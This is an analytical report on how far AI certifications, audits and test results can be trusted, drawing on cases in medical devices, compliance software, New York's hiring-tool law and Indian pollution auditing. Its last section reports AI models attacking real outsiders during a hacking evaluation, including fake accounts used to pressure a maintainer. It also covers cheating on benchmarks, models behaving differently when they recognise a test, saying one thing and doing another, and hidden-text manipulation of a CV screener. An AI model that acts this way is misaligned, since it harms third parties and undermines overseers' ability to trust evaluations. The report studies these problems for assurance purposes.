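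Zeltser, a security executive, identifies some weaknesses in AIUC-1. It does not define an AI agent, so the vendor has wide discretion over what to submit, including which tools and data connections. Documentation alone can satisfy some controls on safety and society. For a recruitment agent, those areas could well include the controls on discrimination, so an employer should ask whether anybody tested them. AIUC also accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents, which gives it several commercial interests in the outcome.

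In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA announced a joint offering. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains that it combines the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments. A buyer could thus get evidence about a vendor's data controls and about tests of its agent from one exercise. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the "business risk" from AI systems and agents.

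### Whose risks does the auditor examine?

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, criticises existing international standards mainly for their focus. They tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Business risk can be very different from, for example, risk to job applicants. The researchers, who wrote in their own name and not the Commission's, also want standards to cover each product throughout its life. They describe ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act", although they consider some of its clauses useful.

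Suppose, for example, that the hiring tool ranks older applicants too low and fixing it would cost €200,000. The firm estimates a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost it €1 million.

- Expected loss to the firm: 2% × €1,000,000 = €20,000 
- Harm to applicants: if 5,000 older people apply each year and 4% of them wrongly miss an interview, 200 people a year

The Act requires the firm to consider the 200 people, even if none of them sues. A manager who considered only the firm's losses would not fix the fault.

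The objection is weaker against ISO/IEC 42001 than against ordinary business risk management, because the standard requires an assessment of effects on individuals and society. A conscientious company would find the 200 applicants through that assessment. But the company sets its own criteria for what to do about them. The certificate also covers the company's management of AI in general, so the part of the objection about products is harder to answer.

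Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, compare the standard with Article 17 on quality management. The first two columns below follow their comparison, and the third applies it to the hiring tool.

| Article 17 requires | ISO/IEC 42001 contains | What a certified vendor might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | No counterpart | A decision on which assessment procedure applies |
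| Design controls, testing and validation for each system | Requirements for the process, with a choice of controls | Proper validation of this particular tool |
| Procedures for managing data | Controls in Annex A, which the company selects | A control that it chose to exclude |
| Monitoring of each system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monthly shortlisting rates by sex |
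| Reporting of serious incidents to authorities | No counterpart | A person responsible for the 15-day deadline |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | No counterpart | A procedure for answering a regulator's request |
| Management responsibilities, resources and records | Largely the same | Little |

Naderi and colleagues work for BSI, which sells certification, and the high overlap they find in the last row is their own assessment. They also wrongly state on one slide that every high-risk system needs a third-party assessment. Their comparison is still useful, partly because they tell customers that the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate BSI sells leaves much of Article 17 uncovered, even though the certificate would be easier to sell if they claimed fuller coverage. EN 18286 is meant to fill these gaps. It was unpublished when they made the comparison in July 2026 and became a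 harmonised standard that October.

### Does a working management system help anyway?

Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 can accept nearly all of this. They claim that a company with a working management system will find it easier to comply with the Act and to trace its own failures. One version of the argument, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls the Act the rulebook and the standard "the operating system that makes compliance repeatable and auditable". For each legal requirement, the company records which test addresses it and where the evidence is.

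Suppose an applicant complains in June about a rejection in February. A firm with such a register could quickly find which version of the tool scored her, which bias report covered that version and who approved it. If the report had left out part-time workers, the firm could correct the test and look for other applicants with the same problem. If its records were scattered over several people's laptops, the firm might never find the cause.

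The argument is sensible, and the last row of the table gives it some support, since a certified company already has much of the administrative structure that Article 17 demands. ISACA's article supports it with reasoning and practical advice, but gives no figures on whether certified companies comply more often or trace faults faster. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft has pointed to Copilot's adoption in finance, legal services and government. That suggests customers value good governance, but doesn't show whether it leads to fewer failures. Better evidence would compare how long certified and uncertified vendors of similar products take to find and correct the same kind of fault.

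ISACA also warns that policies without regular reviews and measurements often fail in audits. The benefit therefore depends on daily use of the system, and an auditor who visits once a year sees only a sample of that use. A certificate gives an employer reason to expect better records from a vendor. The employer can easily test that expectation by asking for one of those records, such as the approval of the latest release, and seeing how long the vendor takes to produce it.

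### How to read a certificate

Suppose that in December 2026 the hiring-tool firm sends an employer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type II report. The certificate is from March 2025 and covers "the AI management system supporting the Talent Suite". The report covers July 2025 to June 2026. The firm released version 2.3 of the tool, with a new underlying model, in October 2026.

The employer should first find out whether the Talent Suite includes the hiring tool, and in which role the certificate covers the vendor. If it covers the vendor only as a user of AI, the auditor may have examined how its staff use chatbots rather than the product it sells. The certificate also doesn't extend to customers. AWS tells its customers that they are not certified by association, and Microsoft tells those who want certification for their use of Copilot to have their own controls assessed. The employer's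 recruiters could therefore misuse the tool without affecting the vendor's certificate.

Neither document is useful evidence about version 2.3, because the firm released it after the auditors had finished. The ISO certificate should run until March 2028 if the firm passes its surveillance audits, so the employer needs the result of the one due in March 2026. The SOC 2 report leaves a gap of more than five months. Firms often issue a letter stating that their controls have not changed during such a gap, but the auditor does not vouch for it.

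Public registries may not settle these points. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) dates its ISO/IEC 42001 entry to 21 October 2025, nine months after Anthropic announced the certificate, and does not state the scope. The employer should look at the certificate, which should name the certifier and the accreditation body. It can then ask the accreditation body whether the certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, since a firm may be accredited only for other standards. A SOC 2 report should come from a licensed accounting firm.

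Exclusions are easy to miss. For ISO/IEC 42001, they are in the statement of applicability, which the certificate normally cites by version or date. A SOC 2 report can leave out the controls of the vendor's own suppliers, which for this tool could include the company that runs the model and receives every CV. It may also list controls that the customer must operate, such as removing a departed recruiter's account. An employer that neglects these can rely less on the auditor's conclusions.

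After reading both documents, the employer should ask the vendor for:

- the statement of applicability, with the reasons for each excluded control
- the latest surveillance audit result and any faults the firm has yet to correct
- the full SOC 2 report, including exceptions and excluded suppliers
- for an agent with an AIUC-1 certificate, the latest quarterly test results and the exact agent, tools and model version tested
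- the bias and accuracy tests for version 2.3, with the metrics, the thresholds and the number of applicants in each group
- a contractual promise of notice before the firm changes the model again

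## How far can the certifier be relied on?

An audit report is only useful if the auditor did the work it describes. In a SOC 2 report, an auditor may state that they checked 40 former employees' accounts and found three exceptions, but an employer cannot tell from the report whether anyone checked the accounts.

### Who picks the auditor and pays the bill

The hiring-tool firm chooses its certifier, agrees a fee and decides a year later whether to hire the same one again. Suppose one accredited certifier finds serious faults at a third of its clients and another finds them at hardly any. A firm that knows its records are poor will pick the second. Standards can slip in such a market without anyone lying, because an auditor can take a smaller sample, call a missing signature a minor fault, or accept a promise to fix it by next year.

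The conflict of interest also affects prices. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that an auditor and a client who have agreed on the result beforehand have no need to collect evidence. An auditor who skips that step can charge less than an honest competitor.

Certifiers say they depend on their reputation, since a certificate from a firm known for approving anybody is worth little. Reputation keeps certifiers careful when buyers soon learn of failures. But a job applicant whom an AI tool wrongly rejects seldom finds out why, so employers may never hear of the certifier's mistake. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation counts for more in markets with a few large auditors, but judging by recent American history, they say, reports in those markets still aren't reliable without a regulator's oversight.

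### What the Act demands of notified bodies

Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider it assesses, that provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, and it may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It must have written procedures to protect its impartiality and enough in-house expertise to judge subcontractors' work. It must also have liability insurance unless the member state assumes the liability.

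The authority that designated a notified body monitors it and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. A body that breaches its obligations also risks a fine. Notified bodies must tell each other which approvals they have refused or withdrawn, so a company that fails with one cannot hide that from the next.

These rules prevent some conflicts of interest, such as a notified body writing a biometrics company's risk procedures and then approving them. But in most cases the company still chooses the body and pays its fee. The rules also don't cover auditors who issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates or SOC 2 reports, who follow the independence rules of their own professions.

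### The breast implants that passed

The EU's best-known certification failure involved a notified body under an older medical devices law. In 2010 the French authorities established that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, had made breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had been auditing the company's quality system and had approved it.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her PIP implants removed. By then the manufacturer was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using an approved silicone.

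In answer to a German court's questions, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, according to its press release *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). But if the body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a patient can claim damages from one.

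The weakness of this standard is that assessors must investigate further only once they see a warning sign. An assessor who visits by appointment and reads what the manufacturer hands over will see few warning signs, especially if the manufacturer is dishonest.

National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon had already held TÜV Rheinland liable to French patients in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared the company in 2015, France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than ten years after the fraud came to light.

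EU lawmakers closed part of the gap two months after the Schmitt ruling, when they adopted the Medical Devices Regulation. It requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. The AI Act doesn't expressly require surprise visits as part of its periodic audits.

An AI company could commit a similar fraud by submitting one model for assessment and selling another. Suppose the maker of the emotion recognition software for shops shows its assessors a model trained on a balanced set of faces, then ships a cheaper one that does badly on older people. The technical file would be in order, so to discover the switch somebody would have to obtain the product as an ordinary customer does and compare its outputs with those in the file. Market surveillance authorities can do this, because general EU law on product checks lets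 them buy samples under a cover identity, but notified bodies have no express duty to do it.

### The Delve allegations

Delve, an American start-up, sold software that was supposed to get companies through SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits in days. PIP had deceived its certifier, but in Delve's case the auditors are accused of barely checking the companies.

In March 2026 an anonymous employee of one of Delve's customers, working with people at several others, published a long list of accusations against the company (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). They alleged that Delve's software supplied invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that audit firms signed conclusions Delve had written in advance. If this is true, Delve was in effect judging controls it had helped its customers set up.

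Delve's accusers relied on reports leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a secondary account, 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typo.

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. That explanation is plausible, since auditors do reuse wording and a typo in a template would appear in every report. But it does not address the allegation that meetings were invented, which somebody with access to the customers' records could easily check.

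So far the consequences have been commercial. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, asked the company to leave its programme. Inc. reports that several customers have announced moves to rival platforms, and WeMoral reports that a class action followed. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

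The price in DeepDelver's account would have been a warning even without the leak. Delve allegedly first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then offered it for $6,000 with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (an attempt by experts to break into the customer's systems) included. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have covered only $30 an hour and left nothing for either audit.

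Some of the checks in the previous section would not have helped an employer here. The reports named audit firms, and each would have looked normal on its own. Their similarity could be seen only by comparing hundreds of them. An employer with one report can still ask to speak to the auditor who signed it, and ask which records they examined and how many days the work took. It has good reason to ask, because IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable for them.

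### New York's bias audits

New York City has required audits of hiring tools for longer than any other jurisdiction. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen applicants with such a tool to have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The employer also hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the result.

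The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In the invented bias test described earlier, the tool shortlisted 20% of the men and 15% of the women, so the women's impact ratio is 15/20 = 0.75. In American practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the tool.

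*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that five months after New York City began enforcing its law on automated hiring tools, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and notices to applicants that the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law applies only if a tool replaces human discretion or outweighs other criteria, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot know whether the employer has broken the law, has decided that it does not apply, or has no such tool. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

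Nearly all the published audits of New York's hiring tools reported impact ratios above 0.8, but an employer with a bad result could decide that its tool fell outside the law or choose not to publish the audit. The published audits could therefore make the tools look fairer overall than they are, even if every auditor were scrupulous.

The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how well the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of these concerned the auditors' independence.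 The comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the responsible department.

*Null Compliance* stated that the department could act only on complaints. The comptroller found that the department could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had found.

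Enforcement may now become stricter. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities.

Article 6(3) lets vendors exempt themselves, a problem the EU shares with New York. But vendors must register the products they exempt, so an authority has a list to start from. New York's officials took their 32 companies from lists published by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union.

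### An experiment with pollution auditors

These cases show how audits can fail, but not whether different incentives would have helped. The best evidence on that comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required many polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the plant's air and water.

On paper, the system was strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for a false report. They could audit the same plant for only three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

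Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and moved a randomly chosen half to new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
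- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Towards the end, the researchers sent engineers to a sample of these plants too, to compare auditors' reports under each system with what came out of the chimneys and drains.

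Under the old system, the auditors' reports were unreliable. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit, while the engineers found 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

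Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network behind the study. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which risked closure or disconnection from the electricity supply. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator seldom punished small violations severely. In 2015 Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could influence the choice.

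The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also caution that they followed the system for only two years and that the engineers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Could somebody re-check an AI audit?

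The engineers in Gujarat used the same equipment as the auditors, at the same chimney, and compared readings in the same unit. Someone repeating a bias audit has no such agreed method of measurement. New York's law comes closest, because its rules require auditors to calculate the impact ratio. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors still decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They may also leave out some historical data, such as certain periods, if they disclose the omission.

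In the hypothetical bias test, one auditor could truthfully report that the tool identifies qualified men and qualified women at the same rate, while another could truthfully report an impact ratio of 0.75. If a regulator cut the first auditor's pay because the two reports differed, it would be penalizing the auditor for the choice of metric.

Agreeing on the metric is not enough, because chance also plays a part. If a tool finds 80% of qualified women on average, two honest auditors who each test it on a different group of 150 qualified women will usually get different results. The standard error of the difference between them is

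√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 150) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

In about 95% of such pairs, the results will be within nine points of each other. If an auditor reported 80% and a re-check found 73%, the difference would therefore be no evidence against the auditor. With 1,500 women in each group, the margin shrinks to about three points.

A regulator could avoid much of this by requiring in advance that the vendor keep a copy of the audited version and the auditor keep the test applications. A second auditor could then run the same applications through the same version, and any large difference in the results would need an explanation. This would catch an auditor who invented results or never ran the test, but it would not reveal that the test was poor, for instance because it included no applicants over 50.

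The Gujarat method carries over more easily to audits of procedures. A second auditor can check the same logs to see, for example, whether 37 of 40 former employees lost their access on time. Random re-checks of even 5% of SOC 2 reports would probably expose an audit firm that signed whatever a software company sent it, and could clear an innocent firm just as quickly.

For more truthful audits to change behaviour, a regulator also has to act on them. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator could close them over a bad report. In New York, an employer that published a poor impact ratio would not have broken Local Law 144, and before 2026 an employer that published nothing had little reason to fear an inspection.

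### Which of these reforms the Act contains

The AI Act relies mainly on rules about who may be an assessor, as Gujarat did before the experiment. It contains little of what the researchers added.

| Change tested in Gujarat | What the Act provides for notified bodies |
|---|---|
| Somebody else assigns the auditor | The provider chooses, except that an authority assesses biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities and EU institutions |
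| A central fund pays a fixed fee | No central fund; fees must take account of small providers' size |
| Independent engineers repeat a random 20% of readings | No fixed share; authorities may check systems on the market |
| Accurate auditors earn more | No bonus; a body that breaks the rules risks a fine or the loss of its designation |

The rule on fees could even do some harm. A ten-person start-up's facial recognition system may take as long to assess as a large company's, but the certifier has to charge the start-up less, so it will be tempted to spend less time on the assessment.

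There are good reasons not to copy the Gujarat scheme in full. Random assignment requires a pool of assessors, and for biometric systems there may be only a few in 2027. Assessors also need time to learn how a complicated product works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that for such products an auditor might stay with a client for several years, as long as someone other than the client makes the assignment. Companies would probably object to having no say over which assessor sees their training data.

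Random re-checks would be much easier to introduce. Under the Act, market surveillance authorities already have access to a provider's documentation and to its training and test data. They could announce that they will repeat the key tests behind one in five certificates, chosen at random, and publish how often the results support each notified body's conclusions. The re-checks themselves seem to require no new law, though the authorities would need staff who can run the tests.

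None of this would affect the maker of the hiring tool, because it certifies its own tool. The nearest equivalent for such tools would be for an authority to pick vendors at random and repeat the bias tests recorded in their technical files.

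## What can test results show about how a system will behave?

Even if an authority repeats the hiring tool's tests and confirms that the firm reported every result honestly, the employer still has to judge from those results how the tool will treat next year's applicants. A short calculation gives an upper limit on what a run of good results can prove. It rests on several assumptions, and recent tests of AI models give reason to doubt most of them.

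### What a clean run leaves possible

Count it as a failure when the tool scores an application in a way that experienced recruiters would call plainly wrong. If the tool fails in a share p of all cases, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a tool passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. A tool with a higher failure rate would pass all 1,000 tests less than one time in twenty. If employers put 200,000 applications through the tool in a year, the tests do not rule out about 600 errors.

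| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Errors still possible in 200,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 11,600 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound. A single failure among the 1,000 tests would raise the bound to 0.47%.

The bound is looser for small groups. If only 50 of the 1,000 test applications came from people over 60, the upper bound on the error rate for that group is nearly 6%. If they also make up 5% of real applicants, or 10,000 people a year, the tool could make errors on about 580 of them. Nearly all of the 600 possible errors could therefore fall on this group without contradicting the tests.

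deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, calculates how easily an overall test hides such a group. In his example, a system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of users and 2% of the time for everybody else. It passes if 400 random tests support a failure rate below 5%. The system passes 85% of the time, and with 1,600 tests it passes practically always. Checking the group separately takes 312 cases from that group, which means about 31,200 tests if the testers pick cases at random. A firm that can collect applications from the group directly avoids most of that cost.

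The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. A firm could write 100 CVs, put ten different names on each and report 1,000 tests. If the tool's mistakes depend on the work history, not the name, those tests provide little more information than 100 would, and the bound is closer to 3%.

### Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

To support a failure rate of one in 100,000, the firm would need about 300,000 tests with no failures. A computer could score that many CVs fairly quickly, but somebody has to decide whether each score was right. At five minutes per CV, checking them would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 years' work for one recruiter.

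Few employers need that much certainty, since the recruiters the tool assists also make mistakes. Engineers who build aircraft controls do need it, and two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot provide it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the engineers could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

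Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 16 months. The hiring tool is closer to this case than to an aircraft. But they add that checking the answers often takes longer than running the program, as it does for the recruiter with 300,000 CVs.

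Fixing faults as they appear in testing brings diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines test data from a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each further improvement takes longer. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

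A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out seems to be another long run of the software. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that nobody could validate extremely high reliability in complex software, even by combining tests with other kinds of evidence. The arithmetic depends only on how many cases the testers observe, so it still applies even though software has changed a great deal since then. To show by testing alone that its model would help with a devastating attack less than once in a billion conversations, a provider would need about three billion conversations in which the model gave no such help.

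### Tests that differ from real use

All these figures depend on the test cases resembling the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability depends on where it is used, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose the hiring tool fails on 1% of applications for office jobs and 8% of those for nursing jobs. If 90% of the test applications are for office jobs and the rest are for nursing jobs, it would fail 1.7% of the time in the test, but 7.3% of the time at a hospital where those proportions are reversed.

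Providers have an incentive to test on easy cases. In deVadoss's simulation of 500 products, each provider described how customers would use its product, and auditors drew test cases to match that description. Products that really exceeded the 5% limit passed only 0.2% of the time when providers described the use honestly, but 46% of the time when providers were free to slant the description. A large enough penalty for any gap between described and actual use brought the figure back to 0.2%, but applying that penalty requires someone to see the actual use.

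AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in 2026 that standard evaluations cap the computing power an AI agent can use, and that raising the cap changes the agent's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A customer who pays for more computing power than the testers allowed may therefore get a more capable agent than the one they tested.

### When somebody looks for the failure

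Random tests measure how often a system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. Suppose a CV-screening tool reliably moves applicants to the top if their CVs contain a particular hidden sentence, one that ordinary applicants would hardly ever write. The tool could pass 10,000 random tests without anybody noticing the flaw. Once somebody posts the sentence on a job-seekers' forum, the failure rate depends on how many applicants copy it.

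The problem is real for general-purpose models. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Universal jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards across many requests. A tester who hires attackers can report how long they tried and what they achieved. But their attempts are not a random sample of ordinary use, so the tester cannot use the formula to calculate a failure rate from the number of failed attacks.

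An AI agent can also do the searching itself. In July 2026 AISI gave several models a hacking exercise with a live internet connection and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no harm resulted. Tests in which the agent could finish its task by the intended route might never have revealed this behaviour.

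### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the tasks usually cover less than its name implies. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model is tested on finding a flaw in hospital software and finds the answer in a file the testers left behind, its score still counts as evidence of hacking skill. A provider that used the score to set a risk tier under the Code of Practice would be basing the tier on the wrong ability.

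Question-based benchmarks have a different weakness. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's study of the July incident, compared what the model said with what it did. The researchers took the summary of its own work that Mythos 5 relied on just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it carry on, with software simulating the internet.

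With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in only three models.

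The result suggests that interviewing an agent may not show how it will act. A recruitment agent may correctly answer that it must not reject people for their age, but the employer would still not know whether it follows that rule after screening hundreds of CVs.

Test results also have limited coverage. The Code requires providers to consider loss of control, but each of AISI's published tests measures only part of it. RepliBench tests whether a model can copy itself without help, and SandboxEscapeBench tests whether it can break out of an isolated computing environment. Both measure capabilities. The experiments on the July incident examine how a model will behave, but only during hacking exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues make no claim about other situations. A provider could cite good results on all of these in its Model Report without including any evidence about an agent that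 manages a company's payments.

Finally, a person or an automatic marker has to mark the answers. Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 both to run the simulated environment and to classify the results, although Opus 5 was also one of the models they tested. Automatic marking is practical because people would take months to read hundreds of long transcripts, but automatic markers make mistakes too. If a marker misses a fifth of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 tests in which it finds no failures rises from 0.3% to 0.37%.

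### When the system in use is a different version

A test result applies to the version tested. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and Mythos 5.1, a later version, in 0.3%. A customer who judged either version by a report on the other would have been badly wrong. The newer version did better here, but the next update could just as well do worse.

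The maker of the hiring tool faces this problem whenever its supplier replaces the underlying model, even if it decides that the change is not a substantial modification. The old test results are statistical evidence about the new version only to the extent that someone can show the change did not affect the tested behaviour.

Testers can also deliberately use a version that differs from the product. AISI ran all eight models without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to see what the models themselves would do, so its figures are not failure rates for the products that customers buy. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, and notes that these models also ran without the safeguards in the company's released products. Those safeguards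 might have stopped the attacks, but finding out how often would require testing the complete product.

### Models that recognise a test

The 100 exercises also show how test results change when a model suspects it is being tested. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, to give the model a reason to look for another way in. The last column gives the models' main reason for going no further, according to their written reasoning.

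| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
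| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models each had 300 clean runs, which by the formula puts their failure rates below 1%. But these were three repeats of 100 exercises, so if the repeats add little new information, the bound is nearer 3%. GPT-5.5's clean record is also weak evidence because the model was mostly stopped by obstacles, such as an account it could not create, and it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

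A model's suspicions can distort such results in either direction. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack because it sees no victim, so the test overstates the danger. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. The test can also understate the danger if a model holds back because it believes someone is examining its conduct.

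This second possibility makes the newer Claude models' good results hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that its conduct might be under test, although it recognised the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. The newer models raised the possibility of a test far more often while working, and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether these models have become better behaved or better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

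Anthropic has been cautious about a similar result of its own. When it replayed one of its earlier incidents with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, both models caused harm much less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the replay is weak evidence of what they would do if they believed the victims were real.

A model may say that nothing is real even when the situation is real. Mythos 5 said so about real people in July. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI has found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic from actual use. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model calls the situation a simulation. This seems right, since a customer's agent could also mistake a real situation for a simulation.

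deVadoss estimates how badly recognition could mislead an auditor. He assumes a system that really fails 6% of the time, against a limit of 5%, and that fails 60% less often in any test it recognises. If it recognises every test, it passes an audit of 400 cases 74% of the time. If it recognises half of them, it passes 9% of the time, and if it recognises none, 0.2%. These are calculations about an invented system, but they show that even occasional recognition makes an auditor's stated confidence level wrong.

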